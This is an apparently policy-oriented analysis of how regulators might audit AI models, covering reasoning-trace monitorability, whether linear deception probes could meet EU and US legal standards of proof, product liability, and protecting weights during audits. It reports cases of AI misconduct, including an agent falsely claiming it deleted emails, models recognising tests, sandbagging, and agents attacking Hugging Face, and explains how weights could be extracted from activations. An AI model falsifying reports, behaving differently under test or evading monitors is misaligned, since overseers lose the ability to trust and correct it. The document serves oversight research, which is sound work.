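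Reading a trace doesn't change the model that wrote it. It makes later traces less reliable only if the provider changes its training in response, and an authority can discourage that. It could require providers to disclose any training on traces, check their disclosures against the training records, and fine providers that conceal such training. It could also judge providers by what their models do rather than by what they consider in their traces. If it punishes a provider because a model considered cheating but decided against it, providers will learn to suppress such passages.

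No study has measured how a legal right of access affects traces, so this remains a prediction. The closest evidence comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator, for reporting Astra's lower monitorability, but it released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The episode also suggests a risk for regulators, since a company criticized for honest figures may disclose less next time.

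In the EU, disclosing how well a model's reasoning can be monitored no longer depends only on developers' goodwill. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's Code of Practice turns this into a filing to the AI Office. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the Korbak paper and has since warned against a race into unmonitorability.

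A filing can also distort behaviour if providers start training for a good score. Davies and Bearman try to reduce this risk by specifying what companies should report without naming the test, and by asking for several measures. A provider that had trained its model's traces to look good might score well on faithfulness while its monitors missed more and more misconduct, and an official who saw both figures would notice. But if providers choose their own tests, they can choose easy ones. An authority could avoid this by running some tests itself, using questions the provider hasn't seen.

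Providers also have a reason to keep traces informative whatever the law requires, because their own staff use them to catch faults. But competition pushes them toward less informative traces, since a design that writes out less reasoning may be faster or more capable, and a company cannot be sure that its rivals will hold back. A right of access for a few auditors would add little to this pressure and would help outsiders notice when a company gives in to it. A public right to read every raw trace would be much more likely to make traces less informative.

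## Whether interpretability findings could meet a legal standard of proof

Suppose a provider tells the European Commission that its model can't help make a pathogen more contagious. When the Commission's examiners question the model, its answer and reasoning trace both match the provider's claim. An expert then runs a probe on the model's activations, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The Commission fines the provider for supplying misleading information, and the provider challenges the fine in court.

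The court must decide whether the expert's evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court may hear it, and if so, how much weight it deserves. The court must also apply a standard of proof, which is how strong the whole case must be before a judge may treat a fact as established.

A judge can admit a probe's result and then give it almost no weight. A very reliable result can also concern something that nobody has to prove. For example, if the Commission must show that a provider gave it misleading information, even perfect evidence that the model lied would not establish what the provider knew, because the model may have fooled the provider too.

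### What the Commission must show at each stage

The European Commission can begin with a suspicion but needs far more to impose a fine. Article 90 of the AI Act allows the scientific panel to send a qualified alert, with its facts and reasons, where it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk across the EU. Under Article 93, an order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". For interim measures, the Commission's implementing regulation requires a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears to show an infringement before anyone has fully tested it.

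| Step | What the evidence must show | What a probe result could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | Possibly enough alone, if the panel explains how often the probe is wrong |
| Order to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk | Support for behavioural tests that point the same way |
| Interim measures | An apparent infringement, and an urgent risk of serious damage | Mainly evidence of urgency |
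| Fine | An infringement, to the standard that the EU courts apply | One item among several |

The last two steps, interim measures and fines, differ from the first two in subject as well as strength. They concern a broken rule, while an alert or an order to reduce a risk concerns danger. A provider that has followed every rule can still have a very dangerous model, and a provider with a harmless model can still break the rules on documentation.

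The Commission doesn't have to meet any of these thresholds before it requests access to a model, so the fact that probes would not convince a court doesn't justify a provider's refusing access. Officials can use a weak signal to decide what to test next.

### The standard in the EU courts

EU courts admit most evidence and weigh it mainly by its reliability. They have no general rule excluding unreliable scientific evidence, so the provider's best chance is to argue that the probe result deserves little weight.

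The courts have yet to rule on a fine under the AI Act. They will probably borrow the standard of proof from competition law, where the Commission also investigates companies and imposes large fines. The General Court of the European Union (2022) set out that standard in a case brought by the chipmaker Intel. The Commission bears the burden of proof and must produce evidence precise and consistent enough to support a "firm conviction" that the infringement took place. If the judges still have a doubt, they must decide in the company's favour, because the presumption of innocence applies to cases that may end in a fine.

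No single piece of evidence has to meet this standard by itself. The court weighs the evidence as a whole, so it can consider a probe result alongside emails, test scores and logs.

The type of argument also matters. When the Commission infers an infringement because nothing else seems to explain the facts, the company can win by offering another plausible explanation. When the Commission has evidence that would normally be sufficient, such as a document recording the infringement, the company has to prove that something went wrong and that this undermines the evidence. Suggesting that something might have gone wrong isn't enough. The General Court confirmed the rule about inferences in late 2025, in a case about airlines, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

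An email in which a manager tells staff to leave a test result out of a reply to the Commission would fall into the stronger category, but a probe result would nearly always fall into the weaker one. The provider in the example could argue that the probe reacts to refusals, or to talk of disease, and the Commission would have to show why that isn't plausible.

#### How Intel won

The Intel case also shows how closely the courts examine a technical calculation. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all their processors from it. The decision included a calculation of whether an equally efficient rival could have compensated a customer for losing the rebate and still covered its own costs.

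For Dell, the result depended on how much of its business a rival could realistically have competed for. The Commission put this at 7.1 per cent, using a 2004 Dell spreadsheet. Intel pointed to evidence from Dell's executives that the figure was between 12.5 and 17.5 per cent. In the first quarter when Dell could have switched, a rival would have needed 7.9 per cent, so the rebates shut the rival out on the Commission's figure but not on Intel's.

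The General Court annulled the fine, finding that the Commission's analysis was incomplete and did not meet the required legal standard (press release, *The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision*, 2022). The Commission appealed, partly on the standard of proof, and lost. The final judgment came 15 years after the original decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*, 2024).

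Like Dell's 7.1 per cent, a probe's inputs can change the result. They include which layer the expert reads, which tokens count and what score triggers a flag. A provider's lawyers will check whether a different choice would have cleared the model, so the Commission should run those checks first and put the results in its decision. The EU courts review the facts in depth, but they can't replace the Commission's reasoning with their own.

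The Commission should also keep its findings separate and state how much of a fine belongs to each. According to an article on Mondaq, the General Court upheld some of the findings against Intel but cancelled the whole fine because the Commission hadn't divided it this way. If the Commission fined a provider one lump sum for a missing document and a deceptive model, and a court rejected the probe evidence of deception, the court could cancel the penalty for the missing document too.

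### Whether an American judge would let a jury hear it

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The side offering the expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets all four.

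Courts judge a method's reliability by five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, but a method doesn't have to satisfy all five. The probe described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) is a good candidate for this test because it is well known and other researchers have rebuilt it. Apollo Research trained the probe on activations recorded while Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tried it on harder cases, such as a model concealing insider trading.

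**Testing.** Anyone can test a probe by running it on answers whose honesty they already know, so this factor seems to favour the expert. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that each of eight published probes failed at least one of three tests designed to mislead them.

**Peer review** is easier to show. The study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. But the reviewers assessed experiments on one model, and an expert in court would probably apply the method to another.

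Probes have measured error rates, which some older forensic methods lack, but each rate applies only to the kind of data used to measure it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set their lie detectors to flag 1 per cent of replies to a standard collection of everyday requests. An expert could truthfully quote that figure for everyday requests, but the detectors might flag more than 1 per cent of honest answers about pathogens.

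Researchers have no agreed protocol for using a probe. Cooney and colleagues average one probe's score over all the tokens of an answer, leaving out the reasoning. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents under pressure, uses only the highest-scoring token. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses only the last token in one evaluation, after trying ten training instructions and every layer of the network to find the best combination.

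Even a sensible rule for choosing which layer to probe can go wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues used one rule for most of their probes, but for two of them it would have picked layers 4 and 5, near the start of the network. They used layers 22 and 36 instead, to give those probes a better chance. An honest expert who is free to make such choices could keep adjusting a probe until it flagged the disputed answer.

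**General acceptance** depends on the claim. Most interpretability researchers would accept that activations contain information about whether a statement is true, but far fewer would accept that a jury could rely on a probe to determine whether a model lied. Von Klinski and colleagues call current probes "far from reliable", and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not think their own probe was a robust defence against deception.

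This last factor could matter most in New York and California, where courts still ask whether a new scientific method has gained general acceptance among experts. The test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure.

A federal judge would probably not let the expert say that the model was lying, but might allow the narrower statement that its activations resembled those recorded when someone had told it to be dishonest. The other side could then ask how often honest answers produce similar activations. These limits apply to trials. An American agency deciding whether to open an investigation could consider the probe result without a judge's permission.

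#### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The federal judiciary has also tried to write a rule specifically for AI. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert, for instance through a technician who can run the system but can't explain the result. The committee published a draft in August 2025. The comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule. It prepared a new draft that would normally require an expert and would require the party to give notice before using the evidence.

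In June the committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were close to shelving the project.

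The delay makes little difference to interpretability evidence, because hardly anyone would offer a probe result without an expert to explain it. Experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, as Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out in an article whose summary appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The gap is in testimony from ordinary witnesses, such as a police officer who says that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

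Experts who use tools that describe activations in words may find the existing requirement hard to meet, because they would have to show that both the describing model and the theory behind it are reliable.

A reasoning trace might more easily overcome a hearsay objection, which is a common one. The hearsay rule excludes many statements made outside court because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. The Advisory Committee thinks the rule is unlikely to apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

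### What one flag is worth

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their probe to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies that had nothing to do with deception. At that setting it caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change someone's mind:

likelihood ratio = detection rate / false-alarm rate = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

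A flag is thus 95 times as likely if the answer is deceptive as if it is honest. Whether a flag amounts to proof also depends on how common deceptive answers are. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest answers, or 999. Of the 1,094 flagged answers, only 95, or about 9 per cent, are deceptive.

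An investigator with other reasons for suspicion starts from a higher probability of deception. That probability must be a little over 1 per cent for a flag to make deception more likely than not, and about 17 per cent for a flag to raise it to 95 per cent.

The researchers who wrote *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* rebuilt the probe, and on a role-playing test it caught 86.7 per cent of deceptive answers at 1 per cent false alarms. They said this matched the original result for that test. With their figure, a flagged answer in the same example would be deceptive 8 per cent of the time instead of 9. A change in the false-alarm rate matters far more:

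| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged answer is deceptive, if 1 in 1,000 is | Chance needed beforehand to pass 50 per cent | Chance needed beforehand to pass 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 950 | 49 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 95 | 9 per cent | 1 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 19 | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |

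Courts don't set percentages like these. Lawyers often explain the ordinary American civil standard as more than 50 per cent, but judges don't require juries to calculate anything, and the EU courts have never defined a firm conviction numerically. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows how much other evidence a flag needs to meet the standard.

Flagged answers are usually not independent evidence, because a probe tends to repeat its mistakes. An expert who treated two of them as independent could multiply their likelihood ratios, get 95 × 95, or about 9,000, and overstate the evidence. In the sandbagging game, the deception probes gave false alarms on one honest model because it used double negatives, and a hundred more double negatives would have added no real evidence against it.

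Many answers together can support a different claim, about how often a model deceives. If a probe flags 3 per cent of a model's answers, an estimate of the true rate is

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) ≈ 2 per cent

This may interest an authority more than any single answer, but the estimate falls to zero if the false-alarm rate in these conversations is really 3 per cent.

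#### When the setting changes

*AgentDecept* shows how different the figures can be in more realistic work. It gives AI agents office tasks, such as deleting emails or returning a purchase, and puts them under pressure, for instance with a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior. An AI judge then compares each agent's final report with the record of what it did. The researchers trained a probe to recognise falsified reports.

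The probe scored a randomly chosen falsifying run higher than a randomly chosen honest one 98 per cent of the time. That figure would impress most judges, but an expert who quoted it alone would badly mislead them. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs. It caught 21 at 2 per cent and all 37 at 5 per cent.

These results don't provide a valid likelihood ratio, because the detection rate is per run but the false alarm rate is per turn, and a run can last 60 turns. If false alarms were independent and had a 1 per cent chance of occurring on each turn, an honest run of 30 turns would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one.

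A provider would also object that although the agents ran on Google's Gemini models, the researchers replayed the runs through GLM-4.7-Flash, another company's model, and read its activations. The probe therefore detected how GLM represented the text. It could be useful to an authority without access to Gemini's internals, but its results aren't evidence of what went on inside Gemini.

### Other explanations for a flag

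Under the Intel judgment, another plausible explanation can be enough to defeat an inference. Von Klinski and colleagues give providers several to choose from.

They had three models answer factual questions twice, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers. A probe from the Goldowsky-Dill study, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, ranked the true answer as more honest in 86 per cent of comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B.

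However, the true and false answers had followed different instructions, so the probe might have been responding to the instructions. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character, the probe's success rate fell to 44 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

Another test separated honesty from obedience. A model was told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. One possible response gave the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the other gave a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". The same probe rated the true answer as more honest only 17 per cent of the time, so it was apparently detecting disobedience more than dishonesty.

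This would be a serious problem for the Commission in the pathogen case. A model that declines to help is disobeying the examiner, so the probe might flag an honest refusal.

A better probe may solve part of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that it could not classify obedience as honesty. It scored at least 90 per cent on the role-playing comparisons for all three models. But they expect to find other confusions. With the model Gemma 4, one older probe was nearly perfect on all three of their special tests, yet it succeeded only 17 per cent of the time when both answers followed the same character instruction, because of some other confusion that nobody has identified.

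The patterns that probes rely on may also be unstable. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's internal representation of truth can drift very far during a conversation. An expert who calibrated a probe on single questions might therefore misread messages late in a long conversation. Sparse autoencoders can also be unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them repeatedly on the same data with different random starting points, and in one large example only about 30 per cent of the patterns appeared each time. A provider's expert could repeat the analysis and fail to find the pattern that the Commission's case depends on.

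A pattern inside a model can accompany an answer without helping to produce it. A pattern associated with false statements may also appear because the model is playing a character at the user's request rather than trying to mislead anyone.

### Experiments that would make a finding stronger

An expert could test whether the flagged pattern matters by weakening it. If the model then answers that it can help with the pathogen, and random edits have no such effect, the pattern probably played a part in the denial. A judge would recognise this reasoning, because courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act.

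The edit doesn't settle what the pattern means, because weakening a pattern that tracks obedience could also change the answer. Edits can also produce false confessions, as they did in the AuditBench experiments, so the expert should check any confession by testing whether the model can do the task.

Changing the input is simpler and easier to explain. Suppose a company's AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 24 of 30 reruns with a certain document in its files, and in 2 of 30 without it. A court can understand that result without hearing about activations.

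Blind replication would deal with the expert's freedom to adjust the method. The Commission could take the disputed answer and 19 honest ones, remove the labels and send the activations for all 20 to two laboratories. The honest answers should include refusals about dangerous subjects, so that some resemble the disputed answer, as innocent people in a police line-up resemble the suspect. Each laboratory would commit in writing to its layer, tokens and threshold before it started. A laboratory guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the disputed answer as the most deceptive, and two laboratories guessing independently would have a 1 in 400 chance of both picking it.

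Agreement between two laboratories is much weaker evidence if both use the same probe, because both results will contain its mistakes. The laboratories should use different methods, or at least probes trained on different data. The field also needs a published protocol, so that a court can check whether an expert followed it. None of the studies above offers one that other researchers have adopted.

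Sometimes the Commission doesn't need to settle whether a model lied when it said it lacked a dangerous ability. If fine-tuning a copy on one or two examples brings out that ability, the provider's statement that the model couldn't do the task looks false either way.

### Whether a model can intend or know

A model is not a legal person under EU or American law, so it can't commit an infringement or a crime, and a court doesn't need to find that it intended anything. Experts can still use words such as "lie" and "know" in their evidence, which causes problems because researchers define them differently.

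Von Klinski and colleagues start from a common definition of lying, which is stating something one believes to be false. But a model can play a climate scientist in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in the next, so it is unclear whose beliefs count. The researchers chose the beliefs that the model consistently expresses as an ordinary assistant. This suits safety work, because a false statement can harm a user whatever role the model is playing. But a model that contradicts those beliefs while playing a role the user requested also counts as lying, and a defence lawyer would point that out.

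*AgentDecept* offers a definition that a court could use more easily. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted queries and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. Anyone can establish that the report was false by comparing it with the log, without deciding what the model believed.

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A model's internals rarely prove intention, because developers don't write the weights by hand. By contrast, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. People had written that software, so finding the instructions in the cars was strong evidence that somebody at the company meant to cheat. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and the same behaviour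 is then no evidence of what its developers wanted.

Development records are better evidence of what a developer knew. They may show that staff ran a probe, saw an alarming result and released the model anyway, or that the training process rewarded the behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, has published how often its models internally treat a situation as a test, so it would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know they did this.

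Weights and old checkpoints can help prove negligence. If examiners test the released version with a tool that was standard at the time and immediately find a dangerous fault, a careful provider would probably have found it too. The examiners should choose the tool before they know where the fault is, since almost any fault looks obvious afterwards.

A provider might conclude that it is safer not to examine its model's internals. The AI Act partly prevents this by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with tools that reflect the state of the art. A provider that avoids a useful method can therefore be negligent for staying ignorant. But as long as researchers disagree about which interpretability tools work, the Commission will struggle to show that any particular one is part of the state of the art.

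### Claims by people whom a product has harmed

A person injured by an AI product has a different route, which doesn't depend on what the provider knew. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

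The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so in the invented case, the clients whom the financial assistant steered towards a fraudulent product would have to rely on national law.

#### Court-ordered disclosure

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and takes account of trade secrets.

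If a medical app recommended a dangerous dose, the court might order the provider to disclose the conversation logs, the reasoning trace, incident reports about similar errors and its tests of dosage advice. An order for the weights would be harder to justify, because the claimant would need to show why the simpler records were not enough.

The court can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost is proportionate. Delivering six billion unlabelled activations would not comply with such an order. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a defendant may also have to create a new document by compiling evidence it already holds. It is less clear whether a court could make a provider rerun the model to generate activations that nobody had recorded.

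#### When the court presumes a defect

If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, which gives the defendant a strong incentive to cooperate. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider that refuses access risks a fine, but the Commission still has to prove any other infringement.

The claimant may still have to prove that the defect caused the harm. But the court presumes this too if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

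Another presumption applies even when the defendant has disclosed everything. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant doesn't have to explain those workings to show that proof would be too difficult.

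Injured people may therefore seldom need interpretability evidence, but a provider trying to rebut a presumption could need it more. The provider might argue that the medical app gave a dangerous dose because the user had typed the wrong weight, and offer a causal experiment to prove it. The claimant's expert could then raise the usual objections about rival explanations and unstable patterns, and ask to repeat the experiment.

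Directive 2024/2853 leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law. An Irish court asks whether a fact is more likely than not to be true, while a German court normally requires the judge to be fully convinced. The same interpretability experiment could therefore meet the standard of proof in Ireland but not in Germany.

Progress in interpretability could also weaken one of the provider's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. Member states may restrict this defence. Once someone has published a method that would have exposed the defect, a provider that never tried it will find the defence much harder to use.

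## Whether access can be given without risking theft of the model

A customer injured by an AI product will rarely need the model's weights, but an authority looking for a hidden trigger may need them. Providers' most serious reason for refusing to share the weights is that somebody could steal them.

### The case against letting anyone near the weights

Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. Anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities, and the provider can't cancel the copy as it could a stolen password.

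Every extra holder gives a thief another place to try. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year. If only the provider has one, the risk is 2 per cent. If four others have copies too, the chance that at least one of the five loses it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent

The real figure could be worse, because a thief will look for the weakest of the five.

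BSA cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND that catalogued 38 ways to attack model weights. BSA also sees a contradiction in the rules, because governments increasingly expect developers to guard their weights closely and control who can reach them, while the Commission asks developers to give outsiders access.

Giving the Commission its own copy of the model would conflict with protecting it from theft. Examiners can avoid most of this conflict by working on the provider's computers, under the same controls as the provider's staff.

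### How safe the weights are now

The same RAND report set out five levels of security for weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, citing two people familiar with the matter.

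Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

Less powerful attackers have also got far into an AI company's systems. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), so OpenAI lost nothing.

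This strengthens the case against giving an authority a copy of the model, since there is little reason to think a regulator would guard it better than the companies do. The case for keeping examiners off a provider's own computers is weaker, because the weights are already at risk there and only the risk an examiner adds matters.

A provider that refuses access on security grounds should have to show how good its security is. Voluntary agreements don't guarantee that it will. When Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, its agreement with OpenAI excluded how far the security compromise extended and how well the company's safeguards worked. According to OpenAI, the compromise of its infrastructure continued after the week Redwood studied.

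### Other governments

BSA's warning about precedent is harder to answer. A government that wants a model for its own army or secret police could demand the weights and point out that the EU does the same. A provider can leave such a country, but it may have staff there whom the government can threaten.

The Commission can limit the damage by only running analyses on computers that the provider controls, because if it takes copies of the model, other governments can ask for copies too. Other governments could still ask to run the same analyses, and a hostile one could use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards and leave with a list of them. A provider might reasonably give the Commission access that it would refuse to others, but it would need to justify the difference by pointing to legal protections and security, and how convincing that is will depend on the Commission's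 own conduct.

### Examining the weights without taking a copy

An auditor who applies a probe to 10,000 answers needs to take away 10,000 scores, or about 40 kilobytes. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up 140 gigabytes, which is 3.5 million times as much. A provider can therefore limit how much data leaves the building without hindering the audit. At a limit of one megabyte a day, smuggling out the weights would take about 380 years. The limit has to cover every way of taking data out, including phones and memory sticks.

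There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | White-box methods it allows | Cost and maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Auditors, and their software after a check | Notes and results that the provider has cleared | All of them | Routine in other industries. Costs travel and supervision. |
| Remote interface | The auditor's code, prompts or training examples | Scores, summaries, or answers from an altered copy | All of them, if the provider builds the functions | Simple versions exist. Deeper ones need engineers' time. |
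| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights from the provider, encrypted tests from the auditor | A result that both sides agreed to release | Those that both sides approved beforehand | The chips exist, but running large models this way is cumbersome. |
| Cryptographic proof | A fingerprint of the weights, an input and an output | Confirmation that those weights produced that output | None by itself | Too slow for routine use on the largest models. |

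#### On-site rooms

An auditor in a secure room can use any method the provider's own researchers use. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that companies in other industries already use, such as screening visitors, escorting them, and giving them temporary accounts that expire automatically. The provider can also forbid wireless connections on outside devices.

Secure rooms are best for long experiments and for reading sensitive documents, though auditors will remember what they read. Auditors also have to trust the provider's machines, which could record everything the auditors do or run a slightly different model from the one customers use.

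A room without an internet connection also makes it harder for a malicious evaluator to use a helpful-only version of the model in a cyberattack, since the evaluator would have to take its output from the room first.

#### Remote interfaces

With a remote interface, the auditor sends an analysis to the provider's computers and receives only the results. This also works for fine-tuning. The auditor supplies training examples, the provider trains a temporary copy of the model on them, and the auditor questions the copy before the provider deletes it.

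The weak point is what counts as a result. Suppose an auditor could download raw activations. The main step in each layer of a network is a multiplication:

y = Wx

Here x is the list of numbers going into the layer, W is the layer's table of weights and y is the list that comes out, before the network applies any further rule. If x has 8,000 entries, then 8,000 sufficiently varied pairs of x and y are in principle enough to calculate every weight in W. Each token supplies one pair, so a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens could be enough to copy that part of the model.

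The provider can avoid sharing the activations by running the probe itself and returning only the score, which is one number per token instead of thousands. An auditor could still design a series of probes that each reveal a single activation, so the provider should also limit the number of queries and have someone review unusual ones.

Even grey-box access can reveal confidential details of a model. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities of possible next tokens may be able to work out the size of the model's internal lists of numbers, a detail providers often keep secret.

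Black-box access, which the industry groups prefer, also carries risk. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six AI companies based in China had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way. But distillation on this scale takes an enormous number of answers, and a provider can easily tell if an auditor is collecting far more than its tests require.

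An interface also limits auditors to what the provider has built. An auditor who invents a new method has to ask the provider's engineers to support it, and they may be busy or reluctant. An authority could therefore use its access decision to require an interface that runs the auditor's own code in an isolated environment with a limit on output.

#### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. It keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read them. It can also issue a signed statement of exactly which program is running. The provider loads its weights, the auditor loads its test questions, and the program releases only the agreed result, so neither party sees what the other loaded.

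Of the four arrangements, only this one protects both sides' secrets by design, but it is still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

Enclaves also work better for fixed tests than for investigations. The auditors in the sandbagging game kept changing their plans as results came in. In an enclave, each new idea could need a new program that both sides have to approve, and the provider would learn much of what the auditors suspected.

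Security researchers have broken several commercial enclaves, sometimes by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. Whoever has the machine can do this most easily. If the Commission hosts the enclave, the weights are at greater risk than the auditor's questions. The provider's computers are therefore the safer choice until the technology improves, although the risk then falls more on the auditor's questions.

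#### Proving which model the auditor saw

A provider could show auditors a well-behaved model and sell customers a different one. Auditors can use cryptography to check for this. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Later it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that weights with that fingerprint produced a particular answer but reveals nothing else about them. The auditor records the fingerprint during the audit, then asks for proofs of answers that customers received.

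Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so nobody routinely does this for leading models. The proof covers only the answers that someone checks, and it doesn't cover the filters or standing instructions around the model. The fingerprint also changes every time an honest provider updates the model, so the auditor still has to decide whether the update matters.

An authority that can examine the hosting computers, as the Commission can, has an easier option. Its examiner could calculate the fingerprint of the file that the servers actually load and compare it with the audited file's fingerprint. This works only if the provider shows the examiner the right servers, but spot checks at short notice would make cheating risky.

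The same techniques could eventually also let a provider prove, for example, that it ran an agreed probe on the agreed weights and got a certain score. For now, rooms and remote interfaces are the practical choices, and together they allow every white-box method discussed so far.

### Who may keep a record of the examination

Providers worry about the Commission's power to have logs of its access switched off, because they want to check what officials did with the weights or code. Without logs, a provider also couldn't tell if a criminal had stolen an official's password. CCIA Europe adds that switching the logs off could break other rules, including those of data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators.

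The Commission has good reason to want the power, because a provider that can read every test prompt could adjust a filter the same day or train the next version of the model to pass the test.

Both concerns are legitimate, but they involve different records. To detect a theft, the provider can log who connected and when, which files they opened and how much data left, without recording the prompts, probes or results it would need to spoil a test. It would still learn a little about the test, for instance because fine-tuning a model uses much more computing power than running a probe, but probably not enough to prepare for it.

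BSA's suggestion of a jointly agreed logging protocol could achieve this and is compatible with the final regulation, which lets the Commission have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary". Recording how much data was transferred out will rarely interfere with an evaluation.

Because of the word "jointly", a provider that wanted to delay an investigation could argue about the protocol for months. The Commission could instead publish a standard protocol, let providers comment on it once, and use it in every evaluation unless both sides prefer something else.

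The prompts and results should also go into a separate log that the provider can't read. The examiners could encrypt it and leave the key with an independent third party, who would release it if there were signs of theft or if a court asked. The Commission needs this log too, because a provider that challenges a fine will want to know every setting the experts tried, and the Commission would struggle to defend their work without a full record.

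CCIA Europe proposes instead to keep the logs on and rely on confidentiality commitments and controlled evaluation environments. A controlled environment would help, but a commitment not to look at the logs is less reassuring when it comes from the company under investigation.

### How well auditors protect what they see

Auditors are an attractive target because they may have access to several companies' unreleased models at once. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

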